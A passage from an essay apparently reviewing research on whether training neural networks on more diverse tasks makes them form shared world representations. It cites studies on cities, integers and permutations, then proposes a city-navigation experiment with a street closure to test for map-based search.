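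Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, trained networks on noisy observations of a hidden point. Each task was to say which side of a line or plane the point was on. They proved that an optimal network must encode an estimate of the point's position if there are at least as many tasks as dimensions and the boundaries point in enough different directions. In two dimensions, two tasks can be enough. The variety of the tasks matters, as it did for the lift tickets.

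Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used one world of 5,075 cities and trained networks to answer up to seven kinds of question about them, such as the distance between two cities, without ever showing them coordinates. Networks trained on two or three kinds of question had much more similar internal representations than networks trained on one, even when they had no kind of question in common. But these representations describe where the cities are, and the questions involve no actions or goals.

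In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 1 to 16 tasks about integers or permutations. In transformers, a probe's score for predicting unfamiliar properties of integers rose from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with 16, where 1 is perfect. For permutations it rose from 0.207 to 0.301, but an untrained network already scored 0.215. Total training was fixed, so networks with more tasks had less data for each.

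That last detail can change the conclusion. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), transformers switched strategy as the number of tasks grew. When the researchers held each minor task's share of the data fixed, the switch did not occur at any number they tried, up to eight, so shrinking data per task had caused it. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026), networks that solved every task perfectly formed the expected representation, but only three of five did so with 20 tasks and two of five with 25. A comparison therefore has to separate what a network was trained on from how well it learned.

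The missing experiment could use an irregular city with many dead ends and one-way streets, so that heading in the direction of the destination isn't enough to reach it. The network would receive only the names of its current intersection and its destination. Researchers would train identical networks on 1, 4, 16 and so on up to 4,096 destinations, with the same starting points and the same coverage of the streets. One series would hold total training fixed and another would hold training per destination fixed. A third would spread the same number of destinations over many cities, to separate the effect of shared streets from the effect of variety alone. Each series would need several network sizes.

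The tests used on the taxi network could then show how many destinations it takes for a map to appear. If storage is the cause, smaller networks should need fewer destinations. If data per destination is the cause, the change should not occur in the second series.

Testing for search would take a further step, such as closing one street. The researchers could teach the network about the closure with a few short trips nearby, then ask for routes to distant destinations that used to pass through that street. A network that searches a shared map should find a way around for all of them, while one with separate heuristics should change only the routes it has practised. Park's results suggest that a shared representation doesn't guarantee that new information will carry over to every task. After training on all seven kinds of question, a network learned about a set of 100 invented cities in the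 Atlantic, mainly through one kind. It could then answer the other kinds of question about those cities if the main kind was angles, but not if it was distances.
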